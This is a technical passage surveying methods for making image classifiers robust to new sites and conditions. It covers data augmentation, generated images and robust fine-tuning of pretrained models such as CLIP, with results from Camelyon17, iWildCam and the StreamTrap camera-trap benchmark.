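Pathologists stain tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, and hospitals differ in how strongly the dyes show in their slides. In Camelyon17's training hospitals, the average colour also differs between tumour and normal patches, so a model can use colour as a shortcut. Gao and colleagues used an existing method, stain colour jitter, to vary how the dyes look in the images without changing the shapes of the cells.

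The method first converts the pixel values $x$ into amounts of dye, using a fixed matrix $M$ that describes the colour of each stain:

$$S = -\log(x + \epsilon)\,M^{-1}.$$

The logarithm turns brightness into the amount of light absorbed, which is roughly proportional to the amount of dye, and the small constant $\epsilon$ avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The method then draws a random factor $\alpha$ between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$ and a random offset $\beta$ between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and converts back:

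$$x' = \exp\!\big[-(\alpha S + \beta)M\big] - \epsilon.$$

Gao and colleagues tried $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. If a pixel is coloured by one dye and lets through 50% of the light, setting $\alpha = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0$ reduces this to $0.5^{1.1} \approx 47\%$. The change is small, but it applies to the whole patch and follows how real slides vary. The method needs no masks, but it requires knowledge of how staining works.

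### Scores at new cameras and a new hospital

The table compares the targeted augmentations with generic ones. The iWildCam figures are macro-F1 and the Camelyon17 figures are accuracy.

| Training | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, ID | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| MixUp | 45.5 | 28.9 | 86.9% | 69.4% |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 | 84.7% | 60.9% |
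| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| Targeted | 50.2 | 36.5 | 96.7% | 90.5% |

The gain on Camelyon17 far exceeds the standard errors, which are below three points, but it comes from a single test hospital. On iWildCam, models trained with Copy-Paste lie above the line that Miller and colleagues fitted to other models, so the method adds effective robustness. The generic methods move models along that line. Even with Copy-Paste, the gap between familiar and new cameras shrinks only from 16.3 to 13.7 points.

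Results for generic augmentations depend heavily on how the network is trained. With MixUp, accuracy at the new hospital was 69.4% in the experiments by Gao and colleagues but 91.8% in those by Liu and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also chose their settings using labelled pictures from other held-out cameras and another held-out hospital, which a developer with only one site can't do. When they fine-tuned CLIP instead of a smaller network, scores improved less, rising from 43.5 to 45.5 on iWildCam and from 96.0% to 97.1% on Camelyon17.

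### Why targeted augmentation needs fewer sites

Gao and colleagues explain these results with a linear model. Each site has $p_{\text{robust}}$ habitat attributes, which affect the label, and $p_{\text{spu}}$ incidental ones, which don't. The attributes vary between sites with variance $\tau^2$, and each picture shows them with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The label is a number,

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^\top x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{robust}}^\top \mu_{\text{robust}} + \text{noise},$$

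where $x_{\text{obj}}$ describes the object and $\mu_{\text{robust}}$ the habitat of the site.

With few training sites, incidental attributes correlate with habitat by chance. If the only camera with a fallen log in view is in savanna, a model can lower its training loss by using the log to predict savanna. More pictures from the same cameras don't correct this mistake.

Let $E$ be the number of training sites, $p = p_{\text{robust}} + p_{\text{spu}}$ and $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$. Let $C = \tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_{\text{robust}}\rVert^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, the extra loss from ignoring habitat completely. With unlimited pictures from each site, the expected loss at new sites exceeds the lowest possible loss by the following amounts.

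| Augmentation | Extra loss at new sites |
|---|---|
| None or generic | At least $C\,(1 - E/p)$, when $E < p$ |
| Randomises all site attributes | Exactly $C$ |
| Targeted | At most $C\left(\dfrac{1}{E} + \dfrac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Ep_{\text{robust}})}{E(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$ |

The last bound requires $\gamma^2 > 1$ and holds for any $r$ between 0 and 1 such that $E > 2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\ln(4Ep_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$. Gao and colleagues' simulations used five habitat attributes, 500 incidental ones and $\gamma^2 = 10$. With 200 training sites, these values give an extra loss of at least $0.60C$ without augmentation and at most about $0.06C$ with targeted augmentation.

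This agrees with the earlier count of background directions, in which each new site constrained at most one more. Targeted augmentation removes the 500 incidental directions at once, so the sites only have to constrain the five that matter. Randomising all the background directions also removes the incidental ones, but it removes the habitat information too, and adding more sites cannot restore it.

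Generic augmentation has no effect in the theory because the theory assumes unlimited images. In a simulation with 5,000 examples, it helped by stopping the model from memorising individual examples, but targeted augmentation did much better unless the number of sites was very large.

The theory also assumes that the developer can randomise every incidental attribute and nothing else. Copy-Paste can only take backgrounds from the training cameras, so images from a new camera may still contain scenery that is absent from the training images.

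### Making one site's pictures look like another's

Learned image translation is meant to give a picture the style of another site while keeping its content. A common design trains one network to turn laboratory pictures into field pictures and another to do the reverse. Two further networks learn to distinguish translated pictures from real ones, and the translators learn to produce pictures that these networks classify as real. Training also penalizes the translators when a picture translated there and back differs much from the original. The method needs unlabelled pictures from the target setting, but no matched pairs or masks.

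Image translation typically goes wrong when the two sets of pictures differ in content. If most of the field pictures show diseased leaves, a translator can add brown spots to a healthy laboratory leaf to match them. Gao and colleagues place such methods among those that change everything that differs between sites, including useful features. *Generative diffusion models for agricultural AI* (2025) covers the translation of indoor plant pictures into outdoor ones, which is what a PlantVillage user would need. But its disease-classification experiment splits PlantVillage and a second collection 70/30, so it doesn't measure accuracy in a new setting. It also generates pictures from captions of the test set, which could leak test information into training.

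Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, imitate another site without training a translator. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of the shapes, while amplitude carries much of the style. The method mixes the amplitudes $\mathcal{A}$ of a labelled picture $x_1$ and a picture $x_2$ from another site,

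$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{A}(x_1) + \lambda\,\mathcal{A}(x_2),$$

keeps the phase of $x_1$ and converts the result back into a picture $\hat{x}_f$. It then blends the two originals directly and combines both results:

$$\hat{x}_p = (1-\lambda_1)\,x_1 + \lambda_1 x_2, \qquad \hat{x} = (1-\lambda_2)\,\hat{x}_f + \lambda_2\,\hat{x}_p.$$

The label of $x_1$ stays the same throughout. Unlike Gao and colleagues' methods, this procedure uses unlabelled pictures from the deployment sites. It also uses them in an earlier pretraining stage. The table shows how much each part contributes.

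| Fine-tuning | iWildCam, new cameras (F1) | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 31.2 | 91.4% |
| Direct blending only | 29.1 | 69.8% |
| Amplitude mixing only | 34.2 | 95.3% |
| Both | 36.3 | 96.3% |

The full method beats stain jitter's 90.5% on Camelyon17, but the model already reached 91.4% before any mixing. Most of the method's advantage over an ordinary network therefore comes from the unlabelled images and the training procedure. On iWildCam, the method does about as well as Copy-Paste but uses no masks.

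Direct blending alone lowered accuracy by 21.6 points at the new hospital and from 92.3% to 87.5% at the training hospitals. It probably makes some labels wrong, because blending a normal patch with a tumour patch adds tumour tissue while the label remains "normal". Small amounts of blending restored detail that amplitude mixing had blurred. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that performance at new sites depends on tuning the proportions.

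### When the source region lacks variety

The benefit of augmentation depends on how much variety the training set already has. Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, trained networks to recognise crops from satellite data. Each example records the light reflected by one spot on the ground in ten colour bands, every five days from May to November (or six months later in the Southern Hemisphere).

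They altered these time series in three ways. Time shift moves the season earlier or later, to imitate different planting dates. Time scale stretches or compresses it, to imitate faster or slower growth. Magnitude warping multiplies the readings in every band by the same smooth random curve, to imitate denser or thinner crops. All three need knowledge of how farming varies, but no masks and no data from the new country.

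| Training country | Test country | No augmentation | With augmentation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | United States | 73.3% | 80.4% | 7.0 |
| France | Argentina | 70.9% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| United States | Australia | 86.7% | 88.5% | 1.7 |
| United States | Argentina | 74.2% | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| France | Belgium | 97.7% | 98.2% | 0.5 |

Tong and Wang attribute the pattern to variety in the training data. The American data already cover many climates and planting dates, so artificial shifts add little, while the French data cover few. The two Argentine rows support this because they share a test country, but the tasks aren't identical, since the French training data contain no sugarcane or cotton. The Belgian row shows that the shifts also add little to narrow training data when the new country is similar.

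Time shift alone raised the France-to-United-States score to 79.4%, accounting for most of the gain. Shifts of up to 30 days worked best. A much larger shift might give one crop the calendar of another, making its label wrong. In a plot of the augmented data, the French examples had spread out, but only within limits. Tong and Wang conclude that the variety of the source data still restricts how well a model transfers.

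### Pictures from diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It can generate a new picture from pure noise and a text description in many small steps, or edit a photograph after some noise has been added to it. It can change the weather, soil or season without a hand-written rule for each, but only if a text prompt describes the change and the model has learned what the result should look like.

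Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested this for a shift known in advance. They had 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage and wanted a detector that would also recognise camouflaged ones. They used two editing models, Qwen and Flux, to add camouflage to the training photographs. For comparison, they also drew plain black bars across the photographs. The table gives mean average precision on real test photographs.

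| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Real and black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Real and Flux edits | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Real and Qwen edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Real and fine-tuned Qwen edits | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |

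Qwen's edits raised the overall score by 13.1 points. Black bars accounted for 5.8 of those points, so much of the benefit came simply from hiding parts of the vehicle. Realism mattered most for foliage, which both editors rendered plausibly. Neither editor could reproduce multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised material that alters surface texture, and the average score on it fell with both. These drops are uncertain because there were only three runs, and their scores varied by about five points. Fine-tuning Qwen on 14 pairs with real examples of this camouflage brought the score back to 76.5.

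The image editors also damaged the vehicles, enlarging some gun barrels and removing others, although barrels help distinguish vehicles. Stein and colleagues checked for such errors by hand. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an automatic filter to remove generated pictures that no longer show the intended class. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining pictures still didn't show it. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the CNS-Bench pictures brought gains of more than 10% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

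Medical studies also report that synthetic images improve performance at new institutions. In *CLUE* (2025), a model trained only on real images had an F1 of 83.76% on another institution's data, and adding synthetic images improved it. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) describes a case in which generated images of under-represented groups helped diagnostic models at new clinical sites. The generator had trained on outside collections and on unlabelled images from the deployment setting, so some of the benefit probably came from that additional data. The paper also warns that a generator can introduce its own biases.

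Results are weaker for subjects that are rare in a generator's training data. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) worked with 362 photographs of simulated injuries on actors and manikins in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*. Four hours of staging yielded only 8 to 16 usable pictures, while a generator could produce 2,000 per class in under two days of computing. The researchers compared AugMix with seven ways of generating pictures on five tasks, always testing on people or manikins that did not appear in the training pictures.

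No generator beat AugMix on all five tasks. The closest was a diffusion model fine-tuned on the training pictures and then used to edit them. When the researchers trained a full ResNet-50, this model beat AugMix on four tasks and lost the fifth by 0.9 points. Each task had only about 110 test pictures, so the result doesn't rule out a real benefit. It didn't carry over to photographs of welds, where AugMix had a mean per-class recall of 80.5 and the best generator had 77.8.

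Zhang and colleagues found three typical faults. Some generators nearly copied their training pictures, some produced injuries that made no anatomical sense, and some produced clean textbook cases. To check for the last fault, they chose about 50 good pictures from each of several generators and gave them to classifiers trained with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on these than on comparable real pictures, and a classifier improves little by training on pictures it already gets right. *Improving watermelon (Citrullus lanatus) disease classification with generative artificial intelligence* (2025) similarly concludes that synthetic leaves can't replace field photographs, because shadows and mulch still caused errors after training on an equal mix of the two.

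### What a few originals cannot supply

Augmentation can place one leaf in a thousand settings, but it remains one leaf. Suppose a developer makes $k$ altered copies of each of $n$ originals. If $s_{\text{obj}}$ is the standard deviation between objects and $s_{\text{aug}}$ the spread that the alterations add, an average over all the copies has standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{obj}}^2}{n} + \frac{s_{\text{aug}}^2}{nk}}.$$

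Adding more augmented copies, like adding pictures from the same few test sites, shrinks only the second term. If all the originals show late blight at an advanced stage, cropping, recolouring or changing the background cannot produce an early lesion.

A generator trained only on the same few pictures has the same limit, because they are its only evidence of what the disease looks like. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) studies generators trained only on the classifier's training data, and estimates how much their pictures differ from real ones. If a classifier misclassifies 12% of real pictures and 4% of generated ones, the two distributions must differ by at least 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On five of six datasets, generators with larger estimated differences tended to produce smaller gains.

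A generator pretrained on billions of pictures can add something new to a dataset, but it draws on its pretraining images. These may include many kinds of soil and weather and very few examples of a rare disease. This suggests using the generator to change the surroundings in photographs of real leaves, and collecting more photographs of the symptoms.

### When the guess is wrong

A wrong guess about what will vary often does little harm. If a developer randomises backgrounds but the farm differs only in its cameras, the model loses a cue it didn't need and still fails on the new cameras. A wrong guess does more harm when the altered attribute carries useful information. Gao and colleagues tested this on bird recordings, which networks classify as pictures of sound. Mixing in background noise from the same region raised macro-F1 at new microphones from 27.8 to 37.8. Noise from all regions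 raised it to only 33.7, because insect calls and other local sounds help to show which birds are likely.

Preparing a model for one shift can also weaken it against another. When Stein and colleagues doubled the share of training pictures edited by the fine-tuned Qwen, from a quarter to half, the multi-spectral score rose to 79.8, but the score over all camouflage fell from 67.5 to 64.9.

A developer can check the label condition before training by having a plant pathologist label a few hundred altered pictures without seeing the originals. The labels will show how often the alteration removes or adds an apparent symptom. The other condition is harder to check because it concerns pictures not yet taken, but knowing how pictures form can help a developer estimate what they will look like. Cloudy light multiplies the red, green and blue values across a photograph by roughly constant factors.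 Imitating it with small random factors leaves a yellow patch yellower than the green tissue around it, whereas a large hue shift can turn the patch green. If the whole leaf has turned yellow, even small factors can make disease look like warm light. The factors also have to stay within the range of real daylight.

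## Fine-tuning a pretrained model on few images

A developer can also start from a network already trained on a large, general image collection. Its features may work on soil, shade and leaf shapes missing from the small dataset. Fine-tuning adapts the network to the task, but it can damage features that would have worked in new conditions. The risk depends on which weights change and by how much.

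### Four ways to use a pretrained network

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns a picture $x$ into a list of features $g(x)$, and the head, a final linear layer, turns the features into one score per class.

Zero-shot classification with CLIP changes no weights and needs no further training images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which were pretrained together to give an image and its caption similar features. The developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a potato leaf with late blight", and uses the captions' features as the classification head. The model predicts the class whose caption best matches the image. This works only if pretraining covered the classes and their names.

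Linear probing keeps the encoder fixed and trains a new head on labelled images. For PlantVillage's 38 classes, the head of a ResNet-50 has $2{,}048 \times 38 = 77{,}824$ weights, while the encoder has more than 23 million. Full fine-tuning updates both the head and the encoder.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning keeps the pretrained weights and trains a small number of new ones. The most common version, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $M$:

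$$M' = M + PQ,$$

where $P$ has only $r$ columns and $Q$ only $r$ rows. If $M$ is 1,024 by 1,024 and $r = 8$, training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. Adapters insert small extra layers instead, and visual prompt tuning adds trainable inputs to each layer.

The best way to adapt a pretrained model depends partly on the number of labelled images. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues tested CLIP on seven datasets with 1 to 50 training images per class. On average, zero-shot classification beat a linear probe with one image per class, but the probe did better with more. Kornblith and colleagues found in 2019 that probing could beat full fine-tuning when images were very scarce, but that full fine-tuning won on all 11 of their datasets once there were more than 30 images per class. Parameter-efficient methods have no comparable rule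 of thumb. These thresholds apply only when the test images come from the same conditions as the training images. When conditions differ, probing can win even with tens of thousands of training images.

### How full fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this with a two-layer linear model. The encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ into a shorter list of features $Bx$, and the head $v$ turns the features into a single number, $v^\top Bx$. With a squared loss, the gradient for the encoder is

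$$\nabla_B = 2\sum_i \big(v^\top B x_i - y_i\big)\, v\, x_i^\top.$$

Let $u$ be a direction orthogonal to every training input, so that $x_i^\top u = 0$. Then $\nabla_B\, u = 0$, and training never changes the features $Bu$. Eighty images span at most 80 dimensions, while a 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. In this model, fine-tuning on 80 images therefore changes the features along at most 80 dimensions and leaves them unchanged in every direction orthogonal to those. The head is applied to both the changed and the unchanged features, but training fits it only to the changed ones.

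A small example shows the damage. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ varies in training and $x_2$ is always zero there but varies in deployment. The pretrained encoder computes $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so a head of $v = 1$ would be perfect. The training data require only that $vb_1 = 1$. Fine-tuning in very small steps keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant and never moves $b_2$, which leads to these results:

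| Starting head | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |
| 1, from a linear probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, but only the last one predicts correctly when $x_2$ varies. Linear probing gives $v = 1$ because $b_1$ is fixed, so only $v$ can adjust to fit the data.

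For the general linear model, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of full fine-tuning. It grows with the misalignment of the starting head,

$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|,$$

where $v_0$ is the starting head and $v_\star$ the ideal one. In the example, $\varphi^2$ is 1, 8 and 0. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't remove the problem.

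The argument for using a probe instead of full fine-tuning holds only if the pretrained features are good and the deployment inputs lie outside the directions covered in training. Full fine-tuning can improve poor features, while a probe leaves them unchanged. This is also why full fine-tuning has lower error on images taken under the training conditions.

### Probing first, then fine-tuning

The remedy is to train a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole network with that probe as the starting head. The head already fits well when the encoder starts to change, so the errors that drive the gradient are small.

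Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on ten distribution shifts. The table lists two of these separately, DomainNet and CIFAR-10.1. For DomainNet, they trained the networks on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a new test set made in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10.

| Procedure | Mean ID accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy | DomainNet, OOD | CIFAR-10.1 |
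|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 55.5% | 92.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% | 79.7% | 82.7% |
| Probe, then fine-tune | 85.7% | 68.9% | 80.7% | 93.5% |

Probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. As the theory predicts, the exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two that most resemble their training sets. Even when the researchers used out-of-distribution test accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing. The theory also predicts that probing's advantage depends on strong pretrained features. When the researchers switched to a pretrained network with weaker features, full fine-tuning scored 71% on an animal dataset under shift and probing scored 66%.

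On the animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 on familiar pictures and 0.0167 on shifted ones. Features moved more on familiar pictures, which fits the theory, but the difference is small. In the linear model, features outside the training directions don't move at all, while in the real network they moved nearly as much as the rest. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about a twentieth, so it may help mainly by keeping the whole encoder close to its pretrained state.

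The smallest training set in these experiments had about 20,000 images, so scarce data alone doesn't explain the advantage of probing. The experiments don't show how large that advantage would be with a few hundred images of leaves.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

A sensible starting head isn't always enough. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's caption-based head and fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet, and its average accuracy on five shifted test sets still fell from 73.3% to 68.6%. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, comes after fine-tuning. It averages each weight of the original network, $\theta_0$, with the same weight of the fine-tuned network, $\theta_1$:

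$$\theta = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta_1.$$

| $a$ | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.3% |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

The halfway network outperforms both of the networks it combines on both measures. It needs no extra training and runs as fast as either of them. Trying another value of $a$ also takes little compute, but choosing the best value for deployment would require images from deployment. When nothing is known about the shift, Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5, which was close to the best value in most of their tests.

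Averaging also makes other training choices less risky. With a smaller CLIP network, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer testing only on in-distribution images would have seen little difference between them.

The best $a$ tends to be smaller when there are few training pictures. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the head on one picture per class, averages close to the zero-shot model did best, and larger values of $a$ worked better as pictures were added. They also fine-tuned the smaller CLIP network on 16 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is still 16,000 pictures in total. With $a = 0.5$, accuracy rose modestly over the zero-shot model, from 68.3% to 72.4% on ImageNet and from 77.6% to 78.5% on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R.

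### Why averaging works and when it fails

If only the head has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores:

$$g(x)^\top\big[(1-a)W_0 + aW_1\big] = (1-a)\,g(x)^\top W_0 + a\,g(x)^\top W_1.$$

Averaging helps because the two models make different mistakes. When their predictions differ, the average usually follows the model with the larger gap between its top two scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model had larger gaps on ImageNet and the zero-shot model did on most of the shifted sets, so the average tended to follow the more accurate model.

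This explanation doesn't carry over directly to a whole network, because a network's output isn't linear in its weights. For example, in the two-weight model $vbx$, the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both compute $x$, but their average, $(0, 0)$, always gives zero. Likewise, averaging two large networks trained from separate random starts typically gives a network no better than guessing. Networks that share a starting point usually avoid this, because fine-tuning tends to stay in a region where the error remains low along the straight line between their weights. Researchers have observed this in trained networks, but nobody has fully explained it.

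The method also needs an original model that can already do the task. A network pretrained without captions has no zero-shot head, so Singh and colleagues averaged a linear probe with the network they fine-tuned from it.

Averaging is harder to do well when the original model is weak. On iWildCam, a large CLIP network had a zero-shot macro-F1 of only 15.5 at new cameras, yet averaging raised its fine-tuned score from 39.9 to 46.1. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for a smaller CLIP network whose zero-shot score was 11.0. Averaging gave 30.8 at $a = 0.5$ and 33.1 at $a = 0.8$, compared with 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison with 35.6 isn't entirely fair, because that score came from another paper's training runs. Within the same runs, the best average should do at least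 as well as ordinary fine-tuning, since $a = 1$ returns the fine-tuned network. The difference between 30.8 and 33.1 is more informative and suggests giving a weak original model less weight.

*Model soups* (2022) applies averaging to several fine-tuned networks instead of one fine-tuned network and its original. A developer who has fine-tuned the same pretrained network $m$ times, with different learning rates for example, uses

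$$\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta_j.$$

The averaged network is often more accurate than the single network with the best held-out score, and it takes no more compute to run. The networks need to share an architecture and a pretrained starting point. Averaging can cancel some of the errors that arise by chance in individual runs, but it can't remove a shortcut that every run has learned from the same 80 leaves.

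### Robust fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to limit the damage during training. The simplest penalises any change in a picture's features by adding $\lambda\|r - r_0\|^2$ to the loss, where $r_0$ is the pretrained encoder's output for the picture and $r$ is the current output.

Morelli and colleagues' method, SAE-FT, is more selective. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses each list of features as a combination of a few directions from a long dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint". The penalty discourages changes that the dictionary can't express and changes that switch on a concept that was off for that picture before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can still give more or less weight to concepts that were already on. StarFT (2025) also trains the text encoder. It uses captions that mention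 irrelevant features, and keeps the network's outputs for those captions close to the zero-shot model's.

The table shows results for the smaller CLIP network. The iWildCam column gives macro-F1 at new cameras, and the satellite column gives accuracy in the worst region.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of four shifted test sets | iWildCam | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% | 11.0 | 18.7% |
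| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 35.6 | 40.2% |
| WiSE-FT, $a = 0.5$ | 81.7% | 64.4% | 30.8 | 40.3% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% | 37.1 | 41.0% |
| Simple feature penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 34.7 | 42.8% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 38.1 | 42.8% |

On the ImageNet shifts, the four robust methods are within 0.2 points of each other, so a developer loses almost nothing by choosing the simplest. On iWildCam, where the original model is weak, both the simple penalty and WiSE-FT score below ordinary fine-tuning. SAE-FT scores highest there, but it leads StarFT by one point and its own runs varied by 1.6 points.

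Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, penalise complexity instead of change. They blend two training pictures in varying proportions, record how the network's output changes and fit a polynomial to it. The penalty is $\sum_k k\,|c_k|$, where $c_k$ is the coefficient of the degree-$k$ term, so it is larger for outputs that bend sharply between pictures. It raised the smaller CLIP network's average accuracy on five shifted ImageNet test sets from 53.7% to 55.3%. Averaging weights with WiSE-FT was much more effective, raising the same type of network from 53.8% to 63.0% on the same sets. The two methods can be combined, and adding the penalty improved results at every value of $a$. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the penalty can fail when the simpler feature is the wrong one, which is often true of a plain background.

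### StreamTrap: training on the past and testing on the next interval

Most of these experiments fine-tune on large, tidy datasets. A wildlife team gets a few pictures at a time, mostly of common animals, and needs the model to work next month. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition Over Time* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamTrap, a benchmark built to match this situation. It covers 546 camera traps from 17 datasets, each with more than 1,000 usable pictures over at least six months.

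The researchers divided each trap's pictures into 30-day intervals and merged any interval with fewer than 200 pictures into a neighbour. After each interval, a model may train on all the labelled pictures so far and is then tested on the next interval. A detector crops the pictures to the animal and some of its surroundings, and the model is given a list of the site's species in advance. The score is accuracy averaged over species and then over intervals.

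All models start from BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-like network pretrained on biological images. Without site-specific training, it averaged 84.3% across the 546 traps. It exceeded 90% at 161 of them but scored between 50% and 80% at another 162, so there was reason to fine-tune at many sites.

Jeon and colleagues first tested fine-tuning on 20 traps chosen to cover the full range of zero-shot accuracy. Naive fine-tuning updates all the weights with the ordinary loss. Their recommended recipe combines LoRA with balanced softmax, which is the training version of logit adjustment with $\tau = 1$. The table groups their results by the zero-shot model's accuracy at each trap.

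| Model | Ten traps with highest zero-shot accuracy | Ten with lowest | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 85.9% | 65.8% | 75.8% |
| Naive fine-tuning on past intervals | 55.2% | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| Recipe, past intervals | 85.9% | 78.5% | 82.2% |
| Recipe, all intervals | 91.7% | 89.2% | 90.4% |

Naive fine-tuning did worse than the zero-shot model at all 20 traps. The recipe beat the zero-shot model at 15, and nearly all of its average gain came from traps where the zero-shot model was weak. The model in the last row trains on pictures from the same intervals it is tested on, which isn't possible in practice. It shows how well a model could do if all of a site's pictures arrived at once, and the recipe scores 8.2 points lower.

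### Why naive fine-tuning failed

Jeon and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that training pictures are scarce and unbalanced. At an average trap, the two most common species account for about 71% of the pictures. The two most common classes have about 4,500 pictures and the two rarest about 49. This hurts performance even without a change over time. When the researchers naively fine-tuned on all intervals at once, the model did worse than zero-shot at 214 of the 546 traps. The recipe reduced that number to 72. At the six traps with the largest remaining losses, training and test pictures differed sharply, for example in the balance of day and night pictures.

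The second cause is change between intervals, as vegetation, light and weather alter the background and animals come and go. The researchers measure the change in species by adding up the absolute changes in each species' share of the pictures from one interval to the next, then averaging these sums over the intervals. The result was 0.12 at one trap and 0.77 at another, where on average about 39% of the pictures would have to switch species to match the next interval's mix.

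The two parts of the recipe worked much better together than apart. On 20 traps, with training on all intervals, the scores were:

| Weights trained | Ordinary loss | Balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|
| All | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| LoRA only | 86.0% | 90.3% |

One possible reason is that large margins weaken corrections for class counts, and LoRA gives the network less freedom to reach such margins. The parameter-efficient method also mattered, since visual prompt tuning scored only 76.6% with the ordinary loss. But naive fine-tuning did reasonably well in this easier setting, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the recipe prevented the drop to 53.2% when the test images were newer than the training images.

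A check on ten other traps showed that two of the benchmark's assumptions affect the results. When the model had to choose among all 1,096 classes in StreamTrap instead of the site's own list, zero-shot accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%, while the recipe's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%. Fine-tuning therefore helps more when the species at a site aren't known in advance. The main tests also leave out species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval. With these included, the model trained on all intervals scored 66.8%, below both the zero-shot model (73.1%) and the recipe trained on past intervals (73.4%). More training on a site's common animals can evidently make a model worse at recognizing its rare ones.

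### Later corrections and the remaining gap

Jeon and colleagues then tried three corrections after fine-tuning: calibration, weight interpolation (WiSE-FT) and model selection. Calibration adds a constant to the scores of species that were rare or absent in recent training. Model selection reuses a model from an earlier interval if it suits the next interval better, as last winter's model might suit this winter. They tested these corrections on 50 more camera traps, all ones where training on every interval beat zero-shot use.

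| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recipe, past intervals | 79.8% |
| With weight interpolation | 83.2% |
| With calibration | 83.7% |
| With model selection | 86.1% |
| With the best correction at each trap | 86.7% |
| Recipe, all intervals | 87.0% |

The corrections appear to close almost the whole gap, but the researchers chose both the settings and the earlier models by their accuracy on the future test pictures. Part of the gain may therefore be luck, and a wildlife team couldn't make its choices this way. Without this selection, the recipe reached 79.8%, about seven points below the model trained on all intervals.

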